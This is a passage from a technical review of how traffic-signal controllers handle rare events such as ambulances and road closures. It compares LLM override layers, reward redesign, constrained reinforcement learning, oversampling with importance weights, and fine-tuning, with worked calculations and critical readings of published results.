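Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, object to letting a language model choose phases. They argue that it is too slow for the timing of individual lights, that a hallucination could give green time to a blocked road, and that cities would have to replace working equipment. They have the same doubts about designs such as ILLM-TSC, where a language model reviews a trained policy's decisions. In their system, a conventional controller runs the lights and the language model changes a few of its settings when an incident occurs, as a police officer might.

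One of the two controllers they used is *max-pressure*, which gives green to the phase with the highest score:

$$p^\star = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{(i,j)\in M_p} c_{ij}\, w_{ij}$$

For each movement from incoming lane *i* to outgoing lane *j* that phase *p* allows, the pressure w is the difference between the queues on *i* and *j*. The weight c is normally the rate at which vehicles can leave lane *i* on green.

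Suppose phase 1 has a pressure of 20 and phase 2 a pressure of 12, both with a weight of 1, so phase 1 gets the green. If a crash then blocks phase 1's road, the queue there keeps growing and the controller keeps giving it green, as the trained policy in the ReasonLight experiments could. Setting the blocked road's weight to 0 reduces phase 1's score to 0, so phase 2 immediately gets the green. If instead an ambulance is waiting in phase 2, raising that phase's weight to 3 gives it a score of 36, which beats phase 1's 20, and it gets the green.

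The other controller uses *model predictive control*. Like the predictive safety filter, it plans ahead and replans at every step, but it looks for the signal timings with the lowest total delay. The language model corrects this controller's prediction by changing the capacity assumed for each lane.

#### Retrieval and checking

The language model receives the time, place and type of the incident, a description of the junction, and instructions to reason in five steps. It also receives relevant entries from a database of past incident reports. Each entry links an incident to its effect on traffic, and that effect to a change in the controller. The first search finds similar incidents, and a second adds entries with similar effects on traffic. The second search helps with unfamiliar events because different incidents, such as a fallen tree and a crash, can both close a lane and require the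 same response.

A second call to a language model, the *verifier*, then checks whether the stated effect on capacity makes sense, whether the change in settings goes in the right direction and far enough, and whether it applies to the right lanes. The verdict and the reasons go into the database. But in the published algorithm, a setting that fails the check can still reach the lights, so the criticism helps only when a similar incident happens again.

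#### First and second encounters

Wei and colleagues simulated one large junction for an hour at a time. The database held six reports, three on crashes and three on roadworks. For a crash in very heavy traffic, the full system cut the average delay under max-pressure from 305.51 to 232.33 seconds, while the language model without the database cut it to 262.81. For roadworks, the improvement was only 4%, and under the predictive controller in moderate traffic, delays were slightly longer with the language model but no database than with no language model.

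The ambulance and the slow-walking elderly pedestrian are closer to real surprises, because the database had no entry for either. The table gives the results with max-pressure in very heavy traffic. Each pair lists the figure for the language model DeepSeek-V3 first, then the one for GPT-4o.

| System | Ambulance delay (s) | Elderly pedestrians who crossed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 97.6 | 29.73% |
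| Language model with a minimal prompt | 65.1 / 71.5 | 4.05% / 16.22% |
| Full system, first encounter | 5.2 / 71.0 | 84.46% / 97.97% |
| Full system, second encounter | 0 / 6.3 | 98.65% / 98.65% |

The fall from 29.73% to 4.05% shows that a poor reasoning layer can be worse than none. A language model told about an old person who needed longer to cross changed the settings so that far fewer elderly people got across in time. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to step-by-step reasoning, which the minimal prompt did not ask for. But the minimal-prompt version also lacked the database and the verifier's feedback, and no test isolates the effect of step-by-step reasoning for these two events.

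The full system did much better, and the pedestrian result is the best evidence here for the proponents' claim. A language model with no report of such an event raised the crossing rate from 30% to at least 84% on its first attempt. But the results depended on the model and the controller. With GPT-4o, the ambulance's first delay was 71.0 seconds, almost the same as with the minimal prompt. With DeepSeek-V3 and the predictive controller, only 39.86% of elderly pedestrians crossed in time at the first encounter, up from 18.92% with no language model.

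The second encounter repeated the same incident after the system had received the verifier's feedback on its first attempt, so the improvement shows that the system can use a correction. For a rare event, the first encounter matters more, because the next one may be years away and may look different. A city could shorten the wait by sharing one database among all its junctions.

The published results for these two events do not include the delay to other traffic. The system also starts from a correct description of the incident, which Wei and colleagues assume will come from cameras or road users.

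#### Why this does not transfer directly to a neural policy

The method depends on the fact that neither conventional controller is a learned policy. In max-pressure, each lane's capacity is a specific number, so a language model can set it to zero and an engineer can see what has changed. A neural policy may have many thousands of weights, and generally none of them represents a lane's capacity. The nearest equivalent is a built-in priority input, such as SIGMA's emergency list.

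Changing settings is also safer because the conventional controller still applies its own limits, in this case 15 to 45 seconds of green, whatever the language model outputs. A wrong setting can still do harm within those limits, for instance by giving zero weight to an open road. Wei and colleagues suggest adding a safety filter in future work.

### Heating and insulin

Researchers have tried similar layers outside traffic. In *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues placed a language model above four trained policies for heating a house. Every five minutes, each policy proposes an action, and the language model either picks one policy or blends two of the proposals. If its output is invalid twice in a row, the best of the four policies takes over.

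Over ten simulated days, GPT-4.1 earned an average reward of 232.7 by picking one policy at a time, 5.1% more than the 221.4 earned by the best policy alone. Tests on matched days suggest that the improvement was not due to chance. Two smaller language models scored 208.4 and 204.5, both worse than the best policy alone. GPT-4.1 took about 1.6 seconds to answer, which hardly matters when decisions are five minutes apart.

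The prompt included the immediate reward that each policy's proposal would earn. A short program could have picked the proposal with the highest reward every time, but the experiment did not test one, so it is hard to tell how much of the 5.1% needed a language model. The tests covered ordinary days, and Demirel and colleagues leave extreme electricity prices, the obvious rare event for this task, to future work.

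Lops, Ramdan and colleagues, in *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, presented a dosing system at the European Control Conference in July 2026. A trained policy proposes an insulin rate every three minutes and a small language model proposes another. How the system combines them depends on σ, the spread of the policy's own probability distribution over actions:

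- If σ is at most 0.01 and the two rates are within 0.01 units per minute of each other, the policy's rate goes ahead.
- If σ is at least 0.05, the system uses 40% of the policy's rate plus 60% of the language model's.
- In all other cases, it takes the average of the two.

A fixed safety layer then checks the result, and stops insulin completely when blood glucose falls below 90 mg/dL.

In simulations of ten adults, the average share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 71.8% with the policy alone to 86.0% with the combined system. Time spent dangerously low fell from 5.3% to 2.4%. Some patients did worse, however. One patient's time with low glucose rose from almost none to 11.3%, and another's time in range fell from 94.4% to 77.0%. The combined system also gave about 15% more insulin, which Lops and colleagues accept may explain part of the improvement.

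The language model contributed little clinical knowledge. The researchers trained it on synthetic doses, calculated by subtracting 100 from the glucose reading, multiplying by 0.05 and adding random noise, so the formula alone could supply much the same advice. The result supports combining a policy with a second opinion, but it is weak evidence that the model can reason generally. The tests varied meals and sensor noise but did not include an unfamiliar event.

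The design clearly works in other fields, then, but neither experiment tested the claim about rare events.

### Language models that run the signals themselves

If a language model can handle the difficult moments, it could also handle ordinary traffic. *Retrieval Augmented Generation-Enhanced Distributed LLM Agents for Generalizable Traffic Signal Control* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, REG-TSC, which has a language-model agent at every junction and no separate policy underneath. The agents reason briefly in ordinary traffic. When an emergency vehicle is at the junction or is due to pass through it on its planned route, they retrieve guidance from past cases and reason at more length, predicting when the vehicle will arrive and how the queues will develop.

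REG-TSC depends heavily on training. Li and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small general model, and trained it to imitate good decisions by a larger one. They then trained it further on its own decisions, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. The reward includes the waiting time of emergency vehicles. The system therefore combines language-model reasoning with a reward designed for the event and training on it, rather than leaving a finished policy unchanged.

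The researchers simulated networks of 17 to 177 junctions, with six emergency vehicles in each of the main tests. In the lighter of two traffic levels in Jinan, emergency vehicles waited an average of 11.83 seconds under REG-TSC, 29.50 seconds without its special emergency reasoning, and 132.33 seconds under the best of six conventional trained controllers. REG-TSC's advantage disappeared in heavier traffic in Hangzhou, where the average wait was 129.67 seconds, compared with 129.17 under one of the conventional controllers and 111.17 under GPT-4o mini, a general model using the same emergency framework.

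The Llama model's result without traffic training is the hardest to reconcile with the argument from general knowledge. With the same emergency framework in Jinan, it left emergency vehicles waiting for 369.67 seconds, longer than two of the conventional trained controllers. Training on traffic cut the wait to 11.83 seconds. GPT-4o mini's results suggest that larger and newer models start with more general knowledge, but a small model that a city could afford to run at every junction may need this kind of training.

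Other systems take the same approach. *DGLight* (2026) guides a language model's training with a network that has learned to estimate traffic rewards, and *ProcessLight* (2026) scores each step of the model's reasoning as well as its final choice of phase. These systems give up one advantage of an override layer, which is that a trained policy can take over when the language model fails. VLMLight falls back on such a policy when its agents fail their check, and the heat-pump system does so when its supervisor returns an invalid answer. Li and colleagues describe no such fallback for REG-TSC, and its agents need about four seconds for each decision even when nothing unusual is happening.

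## The case for redesigning the reward

An override layer corrects the policy's output without changing the policy itself. In the ambulance example, the policy still chooses red for the side road because its reward counts an ambulance as one car. Proponents of reward redesign therefore argue that engineers should correct the objective and train again. This produces a single policy that weighs ambulances against other traffic in every decision. If its inputs show an ambulance coming, the policy can also learn to start emptying the side road's queue earlier than a pre-emption rule, which typically acts once the ambulance reaches its detector, because the policy's return includes the ambulance.

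### How much an ambulance should count

Suppose the policy can observe the ambulance, and the reward counts each second the ambulance waits as *w* seconds of a car's waiting. Switching the light saves the ambulance 20 seconds and holds 12 cars for 10 seconds each, so it changes the return by 20*w* − 120. A well-trained policy therefore switches the light only when *w* is above 6. At *w* = 7, for example, switching raises the return by 20. Raising *w* from 1 to 5 would not help this ambulance, because at *w* = 5 switching still lowers the return, by 20.

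The threshold depends on the traffic. If the switch holds *n* cars for *d* seconds each and saves the ambulance *s* seconds, it is

$$w^\star = \frac{n\,d}{s}.$$

With 30 cars on the main road instead of 12, the threshold is 15. With 12 cars and an ambulance that would save only 5 seconds, it is 24. An engineer who sets w = 10 has decided that saving an ambulance 20 seconds is worth up to 200 vehicle-seconds of delay, and the policy will rightly keep the ambulance waiting when the delay to other vehicles would be greater. A city that wants ambulances to go first however long the queue is needs a much larger weight, or a rule that gives them priority.

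How often ambulances come has little effect on the threshold. If an ambulance is waiting at a fraction *p* of all decisions, switching for it adds p(20w − 120) to the average return per decision. Changing *p* changes the size of this number but not its sign, so the threshold stays at w = 6. (This doesn't hold if the policy can't tell ambulances from ordinary vans, because training then averages their values.) The threshold rises slightly when we account for the queue left by one ambulance, which may delay another. If any ambulance arriving on the main road in the next two minutes would lose 10 seconds, the threshold rises to about 6.07 when one comes every 1,000 five-second decisions, and to about 6.8 when one comes every 100.

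The amount of training signal, however, depends directly on *p*. If an ambulance is present at one decision in 1,000, a batch of 512 recorded decisions has a 60% chance of containing none. At w = 10, switching gains 80 vehicle-seconds per ambulance. That averages only 0.08 per decision, which is easily lost in the random variation of ordinary traffic.

Raising the weight to 100 would make the signal much stronger, but the trained policy would hold 12 cars for more than two and a half minutes each to save an ambulance 20 seconds. A better approach is to set the weight to reflect the priority ambulances should have and to supply enough examples another way, such as by simulating more ambulances.

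### Shaping: faster learning, same priorities

Engineers can also give a learner more feedback by adding rewards for intermediate progress, which is called *reward shaping*. These rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts the standard example from 1998, in which a program learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles and collect the extra reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal.

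Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to the form of the added reward and identified a form that avoids them. The engineers choose a *potential*, Φ(s), a number that measures how promising each state is. Whenever the system moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the learner receives an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Progress now earns a reward and moving backwards costs one. Over *T* steps, the discounted extras add up to

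$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs. The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁), for example, and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero over a long run if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, and the policy has no control over that. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the same result to show that shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies.

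In the ambulance example, extra rewards based on a potential do nothing to favour switching the light. Let the potential be −50 while an ambulance is waiting and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. When the ambulance arrives, the extra is 0.99 × (−50) − 0 = −49.5. If the light changes at the next step, the extra is +50, which discounting reduces to 49.5, so the total is zero. If the ambulance waits another 20 seconds, the learner receives +0.5 at each of four steps and then +50, and after discounting the total is again zero. Switching still loses a net 100 vehicle-seconds under the original reward. A potential of −5,000 would cancel out in the same way.

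Potential-based shaping therefore can't add a missing priority. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a proof of the converse, that an added reward of any other form may change which policy is best unless more is known about the environment. When the original reward has no term for ambulances, engineers want the best policy to change, so they have to change the reward itself and lose the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides.

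Shaping can still speed up learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for several learning algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as starting the learner with better initial estimates of the return. Once the reward values ambulances properly, engineers could base a potential on the number of cars ahead of the ambulance, so the learner gets credit as soon as that queue starts to clear.

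The proof assumes a long run, but simulated episodes can be short. If an episode stops after 100 steps with the ambulance still waiting, the leftover term is 0.366 × (−50) = −18.3, a penalty that the original reward doesn't contain. Setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode removes this penalty. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier method for extra rewards that lack the potential form, which gradually reduces them to zero by the end of training.

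### Penalties and limits

Engineers often write a priority as a penalty. The original reward already counts the ambulance as one car, so adding a penalty of λ for each second it waits gives it a total weight of 1 + λ. The policy switches when λ is above 5.

If the policy loses a lump sum of 1,000 points once an ambulance has waited 15 seconds, it has a strong incentive to let the ambulance through before then. After that, the points are already lost, and releasing the ambulance earns no more than releasing a car. A penalty that grows with every second of waiting keeps the incentive in place.

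Choosing λ is awkward, because few people have a clear idea of how many cars an ambulance is worth. It may be easier to choose a limit, such as an average ambulance wait of at most 5 seconds. *Constrained reinforcement learning* then finds the weight automatically. If J(θ) is the expected return from ordinary traffic, C(θ) the average ambulance wait and *d* the limit, the problem is

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\theta) \le d.$$

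A common method combines the two in one expression, J(θ) − λ[C(θ) − d], where λ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. Training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy for the current λ, and the second adjusts λ according to how far the policy is from the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,[C(\theta)-d]\big).$$

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. If η = 0.1 and the limit is 5 seconds, then at λ = 0 the ambulance waits 20 seconds, 15 over the limit, so λ rises by 1.5 each round. After four rounds λ is 6, and the policy starts to switch for ambulances. The wait drops to zero, and λ slowly falls and ends up hovering around 5. The best policy that just meets the limit holds one ambulance in four for the full 20 seconds and lets the other three straight through. In real traffic, where conditions vary, it would mostly hold the ambulances whose passage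 would delay the most cars.

A limit on an expected cost, such as the average ambulance wait, still allows individual long waits. If the limit is 5 seconds per ambulance, a policy meets it when 99 ambulances go straight through and one waits 500 seconds. If engineers instead average over simulated episodes, and only one episode in 20 contains an ambulance, the same 5-second limit lets each ambulance wait 100 seconds.

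Engineers can instead limit the probability of a wait above 30 seconds, or the average of the worst 1% of waits, which in the example would be 500 seconds. But these limits need far more data, because if an ambulance is waiting at one decision in 1,000, the worst 1% of cases make up roughly one decision in 100,000. They also apply to averages or frequencies over many ambulances, whereas the shield's 15-second rule applies to each one.

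### EMVLight: rewarding the junction ahead

Su, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *EMVLight*, built ambulances into the reward for a whole network, with a separate policy controlling the lights at each junction. A routing program keeps updating the ambulance's fastest route. The reward at each five-second step depends on where the junction is on that route:

| Position of the junction | Reward per step |
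|---|---|
| Not next to the ambulance | −P |
| Next junction on the route | −½P − ½D |
| Ambulance already on an approach | −1 |

*P* is the junction's pressure, the imbalance between its incoming and outgoing traffic. *D* is the fraction of capacity in use on the road the ambulance will enter next.

While an ambulance is on an approach, the policy loses 1 point per step, however long the other queues are. It can reduce this loss only by getting the ambulance through sooner. The ordinary reward returns once the ambulance has gone. The policy maximises its total reward over time, and leaving a huge queue behind still lowers that total.

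However, the design depends on the scale of the reward terms. If the penalty for ordinary pressure at a junction were 3 points per step, the policy would lose fewer points with an ambulance there than without one, and it could gain by delaying the ambulance.

The reward for the next junction is what makes the policies prepare. In the simulation, cars can pull over and open a lane for the ambulance, but only if the road has room. For a road with *l* lanes, a normal capacity of *k* cars and extra space for *C* cars on the shoulder, the ambulance can travel at full speed when the number of cars *n* satisfies

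$$n \le k + C - \frac{k}{l}.$$

On a two-lane road with a capacity of 40 cars and shoulder space for 8, an ambulance can move faster than the traffic only if there are 28 cars or fewer. If there are more, the junction at the far end has to clear some of them before the ambulance enters the road, so a rule that waits for the ambulance to reach that junction would act too late.

The policies can observe the ambulance, and their reward takes it into account. Their inputs include the number of vehicles in each lane, the ambulance's distance, its expected arrival time and the road it will take next. Each junction also receives its neighbours' observations and latest action probabilities, which helps because the neighbours' policies keep changing during training. The training reward for each junction includes the rewards of other junctions, with less weight for those further away. This gives a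 junction with an ambulance some reason not to send too much traffic to its neighbours. Ambulances were also common in the simulations. On the artificial test grid, one set out ten minutes into each 20-minute run.

Su, Zhong and colleagues tested the reward by removing parts of it on a simulated network of 16 junctions in Hangzhou, China:

| Reward | Ambulance travel time (s) | Average travel time, all traffic (s) |
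|---|---|---|
| Full design | 194.52 | 331.42 |
| Ordinary reward at the next junction | 311.52 | 442.73 |
| Ordinary reward at the ambulance's junction | 384.71 | 444.15 |

The ambulance took 60% longer without the special reward at the junction after the one it was approaching, even though the nearer junction kept its emergency reward. This supports the argument that a policy trained for both aims can plan ahead. The size of the effect is less certain, because average travel time for all traffic also rose by a third. One ambulance could not plausibly have added 110 seconds to the average trip, so the altered versions were probably worse at controlling traffic in general, and the ambulance may have lost some of its time to the extra congestion.

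EMVLight also had shorter ambulance travel times than rule-based pre-emption, but it used a different routing method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. The design handles one ambulance at a time. Su, Zhong and colleagues leave the case of two ambulances at the same junction to future work and point out that it raises both ethical and technical questions.

### SIGMA: priorities as an input

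EMVLight works out which junctions need priority from the ambulance's route, whereas SIGMA relies on its emergency list, the 16 zeros and ones that mark the movements needing priority. Payra and colleagues trained it with five reward terms, for keeping to a preferred order of phases, avoiding abrupt changes, relieving pressure, serving the approaches with the longest waits, and following the emergency list. The emergency term is

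$$r_E = -\lVert \mathbf{p} - \boldsymbol{\theta} \rVert^2,$$

where **θ** is the emergency list and **p** marks the movements that have green. (In training, **p** is an average over the policy's action probabilities.) Suppose the list marks one movement. Every phase gives green to four. A phase that includes the marked movement differs from the list in three places and scores −3, while any other phase differs in five and scores −5. Serving the ambulance is therefore worth 2 points multiplied by the weight of the emergency term, and the policy will do it only if the other four terms lose less than that.

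The published experiments, on a simulated single junction, show how much depends on the weights.

| Version | Emergency wait (s) | Average wait, all vehicles (s) | Average of the longest waits on each approach (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned weights | 23.47 | 77.54 | 133.27 |
| No emergency term | 72.37 | 75.13 | 131.17 |
| All five weights equal | 72.54 | 71.94 | 176.17 |
| More weight on emergencies | 18.23 | 79.21 | 135.41 |
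| More weight on emergencies and fairness | 19.87 | 75.91 | 121.45 |

When the reward included an emergency term but weighted all terms equally, emergency vehicles waited as long as they did without the term. This is the result to expect from the ambulance example when the weight is below the threshold. With the tuned weights, each emergency vehicle waited about 49 seconds less, and the average wait for all vehicles rose by 2.4 seconds, well within the variation between runs. The version that emphasised emergencies and fairness did better than the tuned weights on all three measures.

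Most of the benefit probably comes from the input and the reward rather than from the rest of SIGMA's design. A standard learning algorithm, given the same emergency list and the same kind of reward, reduced the emergency wait to 29.55 seconds, compared with 87.44 seconds under a conventional controller that responds to detected traffic.

Payra and colleagues describe the weights as levers that a traffic authority can adjust to suit current conditions. But the weights are part of the reward, so an authority that wants to change *how much* priority emergencies get has to train the policy further. The paper's proof that small changes in the weights produce small changes in behaviour applies to policies that have finished training on each set of weights.

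SIGMA also depends on a language model to write the list. If that model fails, SIGMA fills the list with zeros and keeps running, so the ambulance is hidden again. The average emergency wait rose to 28.4 seconds with simulated failures in 10% of episodes, and to 72.4 seconds when the model always failed.

An average can hide a few very long waits here too. The paper reports that 99.2% of emergency vehicles waited less than a minute, which is closer to what a city would want to know. But it bases this figure on 50 observations, and 99.2% is not a possible share of 50 because every such share is a multiple of 2%.

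### When added rewards backfire

Suppose engineers give a signal policy 10 points for every five-second step in which an ambulance is moving near the junction. A clear run takes two steps and earns 20 points. A stop-start crossing with six steps of movement earns 60, so the policy learns to slow the ambulance down. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) identify this as a general problem with bonuses that repeat at every step, which can favour longer journeys and delayed endings.

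Giving the bonus once per ambulance stops it from accumulating, although even a single bonus can change which outcomes the policy prefers. Penalizing each step of delay, as EMVLight does, reverses the incentive. If the bonus is only meant to guide learning, engineers can rewrite it in potential-based form.

Wang, Tang and colleagues studied extra rewards written by a language model. Most of their tests used small grid worlds in which an agent must complete a task such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. The original reward comes only at the end, so an agent that explores at random may never receive it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function as a short program, and a standard learning algorithm used it to train the agent.

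The model's first attempts sometimes lowered the success rate. In a task that required crossing a gap in lava, agents succeeded 64.4% of the time with no added reward and 38.2% with the model's. In a small key-and-door task, success fell from 99.8% to 85.3%. The researchers found two main kinds of error. In *reward flooding*, the agent collects extra rewards without finishing the task. In the other, the program reads the environment's data incorrectly and so rewards the wrong thing.

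Their repair treats the reward function as a program to debug:

1. Train an agent on the new reward for 500 episodes.
2. Compare its average reward with its success rate. A reward above 0.5 with success below 20% suggests flooding. If both are below 0.1, the extra reward may be too weak.
3. Send the program, the results and the diagnosis back to the language model, which writes a new version.
4. Repeat up to three times, then train fully on the final version.

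On a larger key-and-door task, success rose from 2.3% with no added reward to 97.6% with the repaired reward. On another task, it rose from 31.2% with the first attempt at the reward to 86.7% with the repaired one.

The diagnosis may account for only part of the improvement. Including a description of the common errors in the prompt recovered much of it. The researchers compared the repair process with a first attempt given the same information, using three language models and two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Generating four candidate rewards with the same training budget also did about as well.

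The method worked poorly on simulated running and hopping, where the reward arrives continuously and there is no clear point of success. Traffic control is more like those tasks than like opening a locked door. An engineer could still define success for the rare event, for example as an ambulance getting through within 15 seconds, and measure it separately from the reward. Testing would then reveal a policy that earns a high reward while ambulances still wait a minute.

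## The case for retraining or updating the policy

A correct reward has little effect on how a policy handles an event that rarely occurred in training. If the reward already favors the right response, proponents of retraining therefore keep it and train the policy on more instances of the event.

A policy trained on the event responds to it as quickly as to any other input, usually within milliseconds, whereas a full round of VLMLight's reasoning took more than 11 seconds. It also needs no gate, because one network handles both ordinary and unusual readings.

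A retrained policy can also prepare for a rare event before it happens. The server controller that Siew and colleagues studied can keep a backup copy of a user's service on a second server, but it has to place the copy before it is clear whether the first server will fail. An override layer that acts only after the failure has nothing to switch to unless a copy already exists.

### Practising in a simulator

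In *domain randomisation*, the simulator draws new settings for each episode, such as how fast cars can leave a lane, how often a sensor fails, or when and where a road closes. If ξ is one set of settings and p(ξ) the probability of drawing it, training maximises the average return over all of them:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J_\xi(\theta)\big].$$

The resulting policy can't rely on any single value, so it is more robust but sometimes slower. If the car approaching a wall practises on both dry and icy roads but cannot sense ice, and a crash is penalised far more than a late arrival, the policy will learn to brake early whether or not there is ice, much like a safety filter that always assumes weak brakes. A policy with a memory of the last few seconds can do better, because it can brake lightly and estimate the grip from how the car slows.

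Randomisation covers only what engineers put into the simulator, so those who worry about both road closures and failed sensors need to simulate both.

If closures were as rare in the simulator as they are on the road, the policy would get little practice with them. Engineers therefore *oversample* closures, raising their probability at each step from the natural value, ε, to a higher one, ε̂.

### Correcting for the extra events

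Oversampling on its own trains the policy for a world in which the event is common. *Importance weights* correct this. They multiply each training example by its true probability divided by its probability in the simulator:

$$w = \begin{cases} \varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon & \text{if the event occurs,} \\ (1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose an ambulance is naturally present at one decision in 1,000 (ε = 0.001) and the simulator raises this to one in five (ε̂ = 0.2). Each ambulance example gets a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, and each ordinary example gets 0.999/0.8, or about 1.25. Ambulance examples make up 20% of the data, but their weighted share is 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001, the natural rate.

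Estimates for ambulances are now much more precise, even though this step may seem to undo the oversampling. At the natural rate, 1,000 decisions include one ambulance on average, with a 37% chance of none, so an estimate of how much ambulances matter has a typical error of about 100%. At the higher rate, there are about 200 ambulances and the error falls to about 6%, though estimates for ordinary traffic become slightly noisier.

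Leaving out the weights makes each ambulance example count about 250 times as much as it should, relative to an ordinary one (1.249/0.005). For a single decision, this is the same as multiplying every reward earned when an ambulance is present by 250. An engineer who oversamples without weights has in effect redesigned the reward, perhaps without noticing.

The effect is largest on preparation. Suppose the policy can keep the side road's queue short at all times. This delays other traffic by 1 vehicle-second at every decision and is worth 300 vehicle-seconds when an ambulance arrives. At the natural rate, the expected benefit is 0.001 × 300 = 0.3, which is less than the delay. Without weights, the benefit appears to be 0.2 × 300 = 60, so the policy delays other traffic all day. With weights, the benefit is 0.2 × 0.005 × 300, which is 0.3 again. Once the ambulance is visible, the weights matter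 much less, because the frequency of ambulances hardly affects whether this one should get a green light.

The calculation needs a good estimate of ε. If ambulances come twice as often as the engineers assumed, training will give them only half the influence they should have. (Engineers can use the same kind of weights when testing a finished policy.)

### Backups for failing servers

Frank, Mannor and Precup proposed oversampling of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (2008) to estimate how well a fixed policy performs. Siew and colleagues extended it to a policy that is still learning. They proved that the basic version of their algorithm, which stores a separate value for every pair of state and action, reaches the best policy for the true failure rate. The proof uses the same cancellation as the ambulance example. An outcome's probability in the simulator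 multiplied by its weight equals its true probability, so the average update is the same as in training at the natural rate.

The algorithm also sets ε̂ itself. It estimates how much failures and ordinary steps each contribute to the expected cost, then samples failures in proportion to their share. Suppose a failure costs 4,000 and happens at one step in 100, while an ordinary step costs 10. Looking one step ahead, failures contribute 40 and ordinary steps 9.9, so the simulator would produce a failure about 80% of the time. Fixed limits on ε̂ ensure that the simulator keeps producing both kinds of step.

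The learned values reflect the purpose of a backup. In one state of a test with nine servers, the estimated return was −15.1 with a backup on a different server, −75.2 with no backup, and −81.2 with a backup on the same server, where it would fail along with the original.

Siew and colleagues then ran the trained policies with failures at their natural rate. Their method had a lower average cost than ordinary training and two versions that could not use backups. In the nine-server test, its cost was higher during ordinary steps, because of storing and moving backups, but much lower during failures.

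The size of the advantage is hard to judge because the alternatives were weak. Siew and colleagues say that in the smaller test the alternative policies learned only uniform or random behaviour and kept moving services between servers. This is poor performance even under ordinary conditions, and longer training might have improved it. The comparison also leaves out a fixed rule that always keeps a backup on a different server. Such a rule would need no training, and it is roughly what the trained policy learned to do.

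### What fine-tuning can undo

Siew and colleagues mixed failures with ordinary steps throughout training. A city that already has a working policy may prefer to fine-tune it, which is usually cheaper than training a new one. But the same weights control the policy's behaviour in every situation. If the new data contains only blocked roads, an adjustment that improves the response to a blockage can also change what the policy does in free-flowing traffic, and the data has no examples of free-flowing traffic to correct the change. Researchers call the resulting loss of earlier abilities *catastrophic forgetting*.

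In *MindDrive*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show how soon fine-tuning can start to do harm. They took a driving model trained to imitate recorded driving and fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The model practised 44 routes, most of which it had been failing but could complete by trying different actions. It earned 1 point for reaching the destination and lost 1 for a collision, running a red light or stop sign, or leaving the route. In each round, they collected new attempts and then updated the weights.

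The researchers tested the model on 220 short routes. The driving score measures progress along a route, with deductions for infractions.

| Rounds of fine-tuning | Driving score | Success rate | Success at overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.85 | 49.30% | 66.67% |
| 1 | 75.71 | 48.61% | 64.44% |
| 2 | 78.04 | 55.09% | 75.56% |
| 3 | 77.38 | 53.24% | 64.44% |
| 4 | 74.12 | 46.30% | 53.33% |
| 5 | 73.69 | 45.12% | 48.89% |

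Two rounds of fine-tuning helped, but after five the model performed worse than it had before and had lost more than a quarter of its original success at overtaking.

Fu and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting. This is plausible, but the table doesn't prove it. Better evidence would be continued improvement on the practised routes while the others got worse, and the researchers report separate results for the two groups only after two rounds. At that point, success had risen by 9.1 percentage points on the practised routes (four more routes out of 44) and by 4.7 points on the others. The researchers also chose to stop at two rounds after seeing results on the test routes, so the 55.09% is probably slightly optimistic.

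Driving models built on general vision-language models can also lose existing knowledge when they are fine-tuned on driving data. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, asked fine-tuned models to name the notable objects in 1,000 images of rare road scenes. A language model graded each object as clearly perceived, vaguely perceived or missed. The fine-tuned models kept between 30% and 74% of the recall of the general models they were built from. Engineers use general models partly because they recognise unusual things, such as an animal or debris on the road, so fine-tuning can remove the knowledge needed for rare events.

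The test measures a model's answers about images, not its driving, and a model might name fewer objects just because it learned to give shorter answers from its driving data. A small traffic-signal policy has no such general knowledge to lose, but it can still forget how to handle ordinary traffic.

### Limiting the damage

The most direct remedy is to mix ordinary situations into the new data, so that any change harming ordinary behaviour immediately lowers the return. Oversampling rare events at ε̂ = 0.2 does this automatically, because four in five examples are still ordinary.

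The driving studies provide only indirect evidence for mixing, because neither compares the same fine-tuning with and without ordinary data. Mao and colleagues found that varied data seemed to help. RecogDrive, trained on 13 datasets, kept 71% to 74% of its recall, depending on its size, while four models each trained on a single dataset kept 32% to 54%. But these models also differ in design. One base model kept 68.4% of its recall after full fine-tuning on data from eight sources, but 64.3% after full fine-tuning on data from 15.

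There is more direct evidence for limiting how far the policy can move. Fu and colleagues added a penalty based on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If π₀ is the original policy and π_θ the current one, the divergence in state *s* is

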